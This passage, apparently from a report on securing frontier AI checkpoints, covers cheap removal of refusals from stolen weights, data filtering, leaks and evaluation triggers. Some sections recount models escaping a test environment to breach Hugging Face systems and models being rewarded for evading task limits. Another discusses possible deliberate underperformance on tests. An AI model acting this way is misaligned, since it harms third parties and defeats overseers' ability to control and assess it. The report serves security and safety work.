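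Someone who steals a released model can therefore turn it into a helpful-only model with a few hundred dollars and a little expertise. Clumsy retraining can damage the model's other abilities, and some people who get the weights, such as a disgruntled employee with no background in training, may not know how to do it. But if the weights spread, only one person has to remove the refusals and post the result for everyone else. Stealing the helpful-only version saves a thief some time and trouble, which is a weak reason to give it a higher security level than the released model.

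The same evidence also shows that a developer can't justify lighter security for a released model's weights by arguing that the model refuses harmful requests. If the helpful-only version of a model would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal group, the released version would be too, and both files need protection against that group.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can remove text about a dangerous subject before pretraining starts. This protects every checkpoint of the run, including the base model and any helpful-only version, because a model can't reveal a fact it never learned. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), most frontier companies already do some basic filtering of this kind.

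*Deep Ignorance* is the best-known test of how well data filtering holds up. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on all the data and others on a filtered version. The filter targeted biology that could serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. A program first searched for listed terms such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need review, and the strict version of the filter removed all the rest. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless, which cut removals at that stage from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent of documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the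 compute used for training.

On the public test of this kind of biology, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. To measure what the models knew, the researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance level in the harder format and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

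The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models stayed resistant for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text, which had defeated circuit breaking, did not weaken their resistance.

These results have limits that matter for checkpoints. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably make a model less willing to produce it. The models were also small, trained only briefly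 by current standards, and tested only on multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show how a frontier model would do at a real task.

O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 training steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the bigger obstacle is finding the right text to train on. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset might take more money and rarer expertise.

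Maiwald and colleagues looked at a case where that obstacle hardly exists. They trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and left viral proteins out of some of the training sets. Filtering mattered more as the models grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models' predictions of the effects of mutations improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered models' did on other proteins, but only 36 per cent as much on viral ones. However, most viral sequences are public, and training on them restored nearly all of the lost ability. This training cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model.

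The cost of recovery rose with model size. Between the models with 650 million and 3 billion weights, the number of weights grew by a factor of 4.6 and the compute needed for recovery grew by a factor of three to six. If cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with a trillion weights would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. This estimate extrapolates far beyond a few small models of a different type, but even $26,000 would stop only attackers with little money.

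A newer approach adds active suppression to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of their training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step in the reverse direction, which made the model worse at predicting it. They then measured how many tokens of medical text a model needed to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The figures below are in millions of tokens. "Unlearning" means trying to erase the knowledge after pretraining.

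| Number of weights | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model about twenty times as hard to restore as filtering alone did, and its advantage grew with model size. Unlearning after training added little at any size. There was some collateral damage, mostly to the neighbouring subject of biology. But undoing the protection still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining tokens. The filtered models here also lost their protection far sooner than those in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because a model can get better at predicting medical prose without learning many medical facts.

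The timing of such measures affects which checkpoints they protect. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression was harder to undo when it began later in pretraining, but a developer who waited until 60 per cent of the way through the run would have no suppression in the earlier checkpoints. In a model with 521 million weights, starting at the first step kept about 85 per cent of the benefit of starting late, so at larger sizes a developer may lose little of the benefit by protecting every checkpoint.

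Another technique, which Maiwald and colleagues describe but did not test, confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training so that the developer can remove those weights before release. This has the opposite effect on checkpoints, because every copy saved before the removal contains knowledge that the released model lacks. A pre-release checkpoint would then be more dangerous to lose than the released model. So would a special version for trusted biologists, if a developer filters the pretraining data and later trains that version on the missing material. The special version would need its own protection.

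Filtering can therefore lower the risk from a stolen checkpoint, but only for the subject the developer filtered, and mainly where good training material is hard to find. None of these three experiments tested filtering on hacking, where it may be harder to separate the dangerous skill from ordinary programming. Outsiders also have little information about companies' filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned filtering their data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result.

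### People who already have access

Missing safeguards matter most when people already have access to a model, as staff, contractors, outside evaluators and early customers do. Some of their work requires versions that refuse nothing, and the EU's code of practice for AI has its own provisions on evaluators' access. People who use a model through the developer's systems usually cannot retrain it or turn off its filters, so the refusals, filters and monitoring on that version are what keep them from getting harmful answers. A helpful-only version saves a thief a few hundred dollars, but it can determine whether a plan works at all for a contractor with bad intentions and no training in machine learning.

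People given early access to a model can also leak it. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on the forum 4chan. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, the French company Mistral's strongest downloadable model at the time, in most early tests and came second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the model was Mistral's. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer for leaking a watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had quickly built the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers, and had finished pretraining it on the day the company released its first public model, Mistral 7B.

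The leak required no break-in, because the customer already had the weights. The copy was also quantised, meaning that it stored each weight with fewer digits to save space. Going from 16 bits to 4 bits per weight, for example, shrinks a 70-billion-weight model from 140 gigabytes to 35, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A watermark may help a company recognise its model afterwards, but it can't retrieve the copies. Nobody regarded Miqu as dangerous, so it is less useful as a guide to the damage such a leak could do than as an example of how quickly an early model can be overlooked. Mistral treated it as out of date and guarded it accordingly, although it was at least as good as the best model the company had released for download.

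In more recent cases, people have used a model without having a copy of its weights. In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group had guessed where to find the model, helped by previously leaked information about Anthropic's practices. The group had reportedly used it continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group got in on launch day and that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. This appears to be the incident described earlier, in which contractors misused an access key.

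Anthropic could shut the group out once it knew of them, but Mistral could do nothing about the copies of Miqu. That is a strong reason to give early customers and evaluators access through the developer's own systems instead of sending them the model file. Hosting the model also lets the developer remove only the safeguards that interfere with the work. A biology evaluator may need a model that answers every question about pathogens, but the developer can still monitor the conversations, because logging them rarely interferes with the test. Even a helpful-only model can have some safeguards, as long as someone adds them and checks that they cover contractors as well as customers.

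### What the model itself may do

A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Alignment training teaches a model to keep to its task and its permissions, but models in development may not have finished it, as OpenAI pointed out in October 2026 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A stored snapshot can't act, so the danger begins when a developer lets the model run programs and use other tools, as happens in reinforcement learning and in tests of its abilities, often long before release.

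In July 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, several OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, though the released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

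The missing safeguards contributed a good deal to the incident. OpenAI deliberately ran the tests with fewer refusals and without the filters it uses for customers, to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. It also says that the monitoring OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. OpenAI worked out both figures afterward, when it knew what to look for, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the safeguards work. They still suggest that a model's surroundings during a test can matter as much as its training.

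Alignment training came late, and during a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to get around the limits of its tasks also became more frequent. Training rewarded some of these attempts. A later snapshot can therefore be both more capable and worse behaved than an earlier one, and testing may not reveal this in time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that showed new kinds of failure when staff began to use it. OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of them.

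OpenAI has since begun applying some safeguards earlier in development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also announced a pause in some training, says the company now applies its main alignment techniques across more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models. The company also requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with isolation as the main protection during research.

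Isolation and monitoring protect against a running model in ways that securing its weights does not, but control over the weights determines who can start the model. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access (OpenAI, 2026). Companies normally encrypt weights to prevent theft, but OpenAI also did it to stop its own staff from running the model again.

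## Finding out how capable a model is while it is still training

A developer that bases a model's protection on its capabilities needs to know what the model can do before someone steals it. If a model passes a dangerous threshold in the second week of training and the developer finds out in the eleventh, every checkpoint saved in between has had protection meant for a weaker model. Improving security at that point can't recover a copy stolen in week six.

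Developers have four main ways to estimate capability early: forecasting it from smaller models, watching the loss, testing snapshots as they are, and testing snapshots after some quick post-training. The methods that need fewer resources generally give an answer sooner, but they don't come as close to measuring what an attacker could do.

### Forecasting from smaller runs

Forecasting starts before the large run does. The developer trains a series of small models, fits a scaling law to their final losses and reads off the loss to expect from the large one. This step is fairly reliable, but a loss says nothing directly about danger, so the developer also needs a curve that converts loss into a score on some test. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form of this curve:

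score = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here x is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a fixed sample of text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) followed such a curve closely. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no usable trend. The choice of text sample also mattered. On one test, measuring loss on program code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

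*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains part of why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 will get the question right if the three wrong answers share the remainder equally, but wrong if one of them has 0.4. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities the model will give to the wrong answers as well as to the right one.

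Better forecasting methods have reduced the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced the fixed curve with a neural network trained on the records of public checkpoints. The network's predictions for 66 tests were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve.

Small training runs can help developers compare datasets using little compute. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 25 training datasets for a model with one billion weights, using about a hundred-thousandth of that model's training compute, and ordered more than 85 per cent of the pairs correctly. However, a developer can't tell from such a ranking whether the resulting model will pass a threshold.

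A forecast also assumes that the large run will use the same recipe as the small ones. *No Second Run* (2026), an account of training a model with 30 billion weights, describes two pilot runs and a main run, with changes to the data and settings each time. After one trillion tokens each, the average score on 22 tests was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. A forecast from the first pilot would have been nine points too low. Developers change a recipe to improve it, so such errors will tend to make a model look safer than it turns out to be.

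### Watching the loss

Training software calculates the loss at every step, so monitoring it takes almost no extra work. A developer can also measure the loss on text about a worrying subject and compare it with the losses of earlier models.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 expresses this kind of comparison as effective compute. A K-fold rise means that a new pretrained model does as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. If a developer doubles its compute and makes its methods twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on subjects such as coding and science during pretraining, but said that how to measure it was an open research question.

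Loss is a reasonable guide to a model's capability as long as the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small runs can predict, describes evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities under that condition, even if they differ in size or architecture. But developers change the data during a run. A forecast based on Olmo 3's earlier loss curve would have missed its jump in mathematical ability during midtraining.

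Loss on general text is also a poor way to compare different models on difficult tasks. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on web text and compared this with their ranking on six hard tests. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They then gave each model expert solutions and measured how well it predicted each next token and how uncertain it was. Ranking the models by a combination of these measurements gave a correlation of 0.81. The method takes little compute because the model reads each solution once instead of writing its own.

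The same approach can predict a model's final scores from early in its training run. Patel and colleagues used snapshots from the first 80,000 steps of a small Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion weights, to predict its scores at 1.4 million steps. The typical error on ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. On one test, however, the approach's error was 6.9 points. A developer could try this with expert solutions to dangerous tasks, but the evidence so far comes from this one model and includes no tasks that involve many steps of tool use.

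### Testing snapshots directly

For a direct test, the developer loads a snapshot, gives it a set of tasks and has a program grade the answers. The cost is modest for short questions but higher for tasks that keep a model working for hours. Tests with people are slower still. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that a large study of whether a model helps people do harm can take months, while frontier models advance week to week. It proposes estimating the harmful help, U, from ordinary test scores B₁, B₂ and so on:

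U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + …

Researchers would fit the weights β to studies of older models and run new human trials only for spot checks and when the estimate passes a set limit. The estimate would be much faster, but its accuracy would be limited by how well the ordinary tests predict the harm.

Base models do badly on realistic tests for reasons that have little to do with their knowledge. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that involve repairing real faults in software projects. Five of them solved nothing, yet the post-trained versions solved between 39 and 81 per cent of the tasks. The base models could not reliably produce the commands needed to open files and run programs.

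Easier tests avoid this problem but may not predict how a model will perform after post-training. Across ten base models, scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, so models that did better on the easy test had a slight tendency to do worse on the hard one. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar weakness in medicine, where scores on knowledge tests were only weakly related to how well the post-trained models answered open-ended health questions.

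Yu and colleagues found a way around the problem. They took records of strong AI models successfully repairing software, replayed each one and ran the project's own tests after every change to the code. This identified the decisive step, the first at which the tests passed. They then placed a base model just before that step and measured its ability in three ways: how probable it found the successful action, whether it could pick that action out of four, and whether it could write a working repair of its own in several attempts. The first measure is

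bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p

where B is the length of the action in bytes and p is the probability the model gave to each token in it. A lower figure is better. Its ranking of the ten base models had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking of their post-trained versions, and the other two measures reached 0.87 and 0.95.

These measures rank models, but a developer would still have to work out which value corresponds to a dangerous level of skill. The measures also require a record of someone succeeding at the task. If a new model is about to become the first that can carry out some attack, no earlier model can supply that record, so human experts would have to write it.

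### Briefly post-training a snapshot first

A developer can measure a snapshot's real ability more accurately by briefly training a copy of it on worked examples. *No Second Run* describes doing this repeatedly during a training run. Each round made one pass, or two for earlier snapshots, through 6.33 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instructions. One pass is about 0.05 per cent of the 11.8 trillion tokens used in pretraining.

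Between 4.1 and 7 trillion training tokens, the average score of the raw snapshots stayed near 61, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion, raw scores were again nearly flat, while fine-tuned scores rose from 70.5 to 72.9. The raw and fine-tuned scores come from different sets of tests, so only their trends are comparable. The team also didn't repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. Still, a developer who looked only at the raw scores might have concluded that the model had stopped improving and that a snapshot from the middle of the run was as capable as a late one.

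Brief post-training still understates what full post-training can achieve. Yu and colleagues trained three base models on the same 16.8 billion tokens and compared them with the versions their developers released. The scores are percentages on SWE-bench Verified.

| Base model | After brief post-training | Developer's released version |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 53.1 | 60.5 |
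| Qwen 3.5 35B | 61.2 | 69.2 |

The version with brief post-training scored 7 to 10 points lower each time. Differences in the test software may explain part of the gap, but a developer should treat a score after brief post-training as a lower limit on what a well-equipped thief could reach.

A series of such scores can also show how much further training a thief would need. *No Second Run* reports that, for most models, the score rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the amount of post-training data:

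s(N) = b + k·log₁₀(N/N₀)

Here b is the score after a first amount of data N₀, and k is the gain for every tenfold increase in data. Suppose a snapshot scores 30 after one billion tokens and gains 12 points per tenfold increase, and the dangerous level is 54. The thief would need two tenfold increases, to 100 billion tokens. The team used the formula to compare base models. Applying it to theft assumes the gain per tenfold increase stays constant well beyond the measured points.

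An earlier post-trained version of the same base model can also help. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) used one to predict which problems a new round of post-training would improve. The predictions' correlation with the actual gains was 0.37 for one base model and 0.28 for another, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the best signals from the base models themselves. These predictions are weak, and a base model in its first round of post-training has no earlier version to use.

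### Sudden jumps

All four methods work better when ability grows steadily. Some researchers have argued that certain abilities are emergent, meaning that larger models have them, smaller models don't, and nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models. If dangerous skills are emergent, last month's test result may be little help in judging what the model can do today.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many jumps come from the way testers compute scores. If an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only when every token is right, then

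accuracy ≈ p^L

where p is the chance of getting one token right. As in tasks with many steps, small differences multiply: for an answer of 50 tokens, accuracy is 0.5 per cent when p is 0.90 but 60.5 per cent when p is 0.99. A model with 0.5 per cent accuracy will also get nothing right on a 100-question test about 60 per cent of the time, so it can easily appear to have no ability at all. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the arithmetic of the GPT-3 models improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps occurred under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

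This argument is only partly reassuring to someone guarding a model. Many attacks also fail if any single step fails, so a model's usefulness to an attacker can rise sharply even while its underlying skill improves gradually. But the same argument implies that testers can see the rise coming if they score each step separately, since they may find steady progress while the rate of complete success is still zero.

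Later work suggests that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints with continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct answer, and still found that performance on two knowledge tests began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain point.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that chance plays a large part in whether a model learns a skill. The researchers trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups. Some could add numbers longer than those in their training data, and others failed almost completely. The two groups also appeared when error was measured on a continuous scale. Once models were large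 enough to learn the skill, the share that succeeded rose gradually with size, although performance in a single series of increasingly large models could appear to jump. The same split appeared when the researchers partly reset a small language model and retrained it 80 times.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports sudden jumps in capability within single training runs. It covers ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two neighbouring snapshots. The timing varied between runs. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. A developer who expects a skill to appear at the same point as in a smaller run may therefore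 check for it too late.

Abrupt changes can sometimes be predicted. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted, for individual runs, when a model would form induction heads, internal components that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The forecast relied on a change inside the model that came before the skill. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fine-tuned models on tasks they couldn't yet do and used their response to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. These methods work for known skills with clear tests. The studies of jumps also used small models and simple tasks, so they don't establish how suddenly a frontier model might learn to break into a computer system.

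### Why a low score proves little

A high score on a sound test shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. With base models, the prompt is often the reason. *No Second Run* reports that the same snapshot's HumanEval score depended on how the team set up the test, and that the best setup changed during training. The team therefore used the highest score from any setup. A base model may also imitate the kind of author its prompt suggests, so it can make a student's mistakes when a question looks like homework.

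Missing tools have a similar effect. A model may know how to find a software flaw but fail a test because it has no way to run the program or correct its first attempt. The low score then reflects only what the model can do with the tools it had in the test, and a thief could supply better ones.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. A model could hold back if it recognised that it was being tested and training had given it a goal that a high score would undermine. This seems unlikely in an early base model but becomes more plausible after reinforcement learning has taught a model to plan. Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions may reveal a hidden skill, and so may measuring the probability it assigns to a solution someone else wrote, but neither method can prove that nothing remains hidden.

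Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with several of these problems by requiring testers to assume that someone might steal the model. They had to test versions without refusal training, fine-tune them at least for following instructions and using tools, and account for other resources a realistic attacker would have. They also had to allow for improvements a thief might make in the months after the test. This allowance should be larger for a snapshot, because a thief could also continue its pretraining.

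### Trigger points and safety buffers

Developers cannot run a full set of tests on every snapshot, so they set trigger points in advance. Anthropic's 2025 policy required full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic included the six-month rule because it had no good way to express such improvements as compute. Other companies have promised different intervals, and the EU's code of practice also uses trigger points.

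Consider a hypothetical run that adds half a unit of effective compute a week. The developer tests the model at 1 unit, in week 2, and finds it just below a dangerous threshold. The model passes the threshold almost immediately afterwards. The next test comes after a fourfold rise, at 4 units, in week 8. The result takes three weeks, and training continues in the meantime. When the developer learns in week 11 that the model is dangerous, the model has reached 5.5 units, five and a half times the threshold. In general,

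worst overshoot = g + r·t/C

where g is the rise between tests, r is the effective compute added per week, t is the number of weeks until the result, and C is the level at the last test. With these numbers, that is 4 + 0.5 × 3/1 = 5.5.

| Testing interval | Training while waiting for the result | Weeks past the threshold before anyone knows | Effective compute by then, as a multiple of the threshold |
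|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold rise | Continues | 9 | 5.5 |
| Fourfold rise | Stops | 9 | 4 |
| Doubling | Continues | 5 | 3.5 |
| Doubling | Stops | 5 | 2 |

Stopping the run during the test limits how capable the model becomes, but it doesn't shorten the time dangerous snapshots spend under weak protection. More frequent testing helps with both. But even if the developer tested continuously, the model could reach 2.5 times the threshold during a three-week wait.

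A safety buffer covers the remaining gap by requiring the developer to act before the model reaches the threshold. In this example, the developer should strengthen protection unless the test shows that the model would still be below the threshold with 5.5 times its present effective compute. If the upgrade takes four weeks, the run adds another 2 units in that time, so the buffer must be 7.5 times. A developer that prepares the stronger protection in advance can use a smaller buffer.

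Nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach the threshold, so the developer must set the buffer in test-score points. Suppose the score rises by 6 points with each doubling of effective compute, and 60 counts as dangerous. A 5.5-fold increase in effective compute is about two and a half doublings, or 15 points, so the developer should act at 45. If its quick post-training might leave the score 10 points too low, it should act at 35. With a buffer this wide, the developer will sometimes apply strict protection to a model that would never have reached the threshold.

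The calculation assumes that scores rise steadily. A sudden jump or the start of post-training could take a model past the buffer between two tests. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved sharply in mathematics with far too little extra compute to set off a fourfold trigger. Developers therefore need separate trigger points before and during reinforcement learning. They can also test more often as a model approaches dangerous capabilities. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model was just below the threshold, the officer in charge could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

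### Two decisions made before the answer was clear

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not used for any earlier model. ASL-3 included stronger security for the model's weights against criminal groups and other non-state attackers. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

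Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had passed the capability threshold for ASL-3 when it activated those protections. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had improved on some related biology tests but was still far enough below the threshold to rule out needing ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that ASL-3 was necessary, and its policy required it to treat such a model as if it had passed the threshold. The company was still evaluating Opus 4 at launch and said it might return to lighter protection if the results allowed. It also noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold, so the wait for a result is likely to be longest when a delay matters most.

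The protections were ready because Anthropic had decided, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to prepare them for its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. If it had waited until launch to decide, the protections would have come too late for the snapshots, since the model had already finished training.

OpenAI faced a similar decision about hacking in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, says that OpenAI concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model Astra, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days. OpenAI later dated the judgment to 7 August itself. A model is rated Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a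 general instruction. OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of the weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work with experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The perfect score alone would have been poor evidence of how far Astra had advanced, because all models that solve every problem in a test get the same score.

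Confirmation came 25 days after the first judgment, close to the three weeks in the worked example. Because OpenAI acted on the early doubt, it could begin strengthening its controls after only a few days of tests. In the worked example, cutting the wait from three weeks to four days would reduce the overshoot from 5.5 times the threshold to about 4.3. The rest of the overshoot comes from the interval between tests, which only more frequent testing or a wider buffer can deal with.

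## When developers' own frameworks require protection to begin

Anthropic strengthened its security for Opus 4, and OpenAI did so for Astra, under rules the companies had written for themselves. These rules, often called a frontier safety framework, list the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the protection it will add if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, originally compared three frameworks. All three set conditions for halting development if protections fell short, and they generally provided for tests during training as well as before and after release.

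The two best-known frameworks have since moved in opposite directions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its explicit rule about weights still in training. OpenAI, whose rules had mostly covered its own releases, added rules for training runs over the second half of 2026.

Anyone guarding a checkpoint needs to know what event starts the duty to protect it, whether the duty covers weights still in training, what the developer must do if its security isn't ready, and how much the developer can decide for itself.

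### Anthropic's rule on pausing a run

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate protections were in place. Because the commitment covered training, even this first version applied to checkpoints. It required Anthropic to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months.

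The first version also had a safety buffer of six times effective compute. If a test showed that a model would stay below the dangerous level with six times its present effective compute, and the next test was due at four times, effective compute could grow by another 50% (6/4 = 1.5) while staff ran that test. In the earlier hypothetical run, where the model could reach 5.5 times the threshold before anyone knew, this buffer would have been just large enough. It would have been too small if the developer then needed four more weeks to improve its security.

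In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reproduces an October 2024 review of where it had fallen short. No available technique could confidently predict far enough ahead to establish the sixfold buffer, so in one domain Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to do so and had relied on rough predictions instead. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, extended the testing interval to six months and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

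Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, had the most detailed rules on unfinished models. Anthropic had to strengthen protection once it could no longer show that a model was safely below a threshold. It aimed to determine this within about a month of the event that triggered full testing. The requirement applied even before release, because it covered any model the company wanted to "deploy or store". A finished model on a company server therefore needed the same security as one that customers were using.

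Anthropic also planned for the possibility that a model would need the ASL-3 security standard before the company could provide it. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the official in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to put in place, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights, though it expected this to be rare.

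Under the pretraining rule, Anthropic would not train another model to the level of the one that required the security standard until that standard was met. Staff would compare the two models during pretraining and pause the run if the new one reached the old one's effective compute. Training could resume once the stronger security was in place, even if the filters and other safeguards for customers were not. This order makes sense for checkpoints because a thief can steal weights during training, before customers have a chance to misuse the model.

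A simple formula gives the point in a run at which such a pause would come:

share of the run completed = C₁ / (C₂ × e)

C₁ is the training compute of the model that needs stronger security, C₂ is the compute planned for the new run, and e is how many times more efficient the new methods are. Suppose the new run has four times the compute and its methods are twice as efficient. It catches up after 1/(4 × 2), or 12.5 per cent, of its planned compute. In a 100-day run at a steady pace, that is day 12 or 13, so a developer that started improving its security on the first day would have less than two weeks to finish. In practice the pause might come somewhat later, because Anthropic planned to compare performance and a raw snapshot scores below its potential. That delay would be a flaw in the test, since a thief could recover some of the missing performance.

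The rule applied only when Anthropic had found that a model needed stronger security and had not yet put that security in place. After the company activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, the rule would not require a pause until a model needed the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic had not yet specified ASL-4, and had promised only to specify the protections for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. The comparison also relied on effective compute, which is a poor measure of what reinforcement learning adds. Version 2.2 set no fixed threshold for hacking ability and listed it as a subject for continuing assessment, so a model like Astra, dangerous mainly for its hacking skills, would not automatically have required stronger security.

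Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4, also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. ASL-3 covered criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists and ordinary employees, but not states that targeted Anthropic with novel methods. The new version also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people with lasting access to systems that process weights, or the ability to request temporary access. Many of the researchers who work with checkpoints every day would meet that definition. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders as well as cybercrime syndicates. Anthropic's exclusion of these insiders matters more for checkpoints than for released models, because more people need to open checkpoints.

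### What version 3 changed
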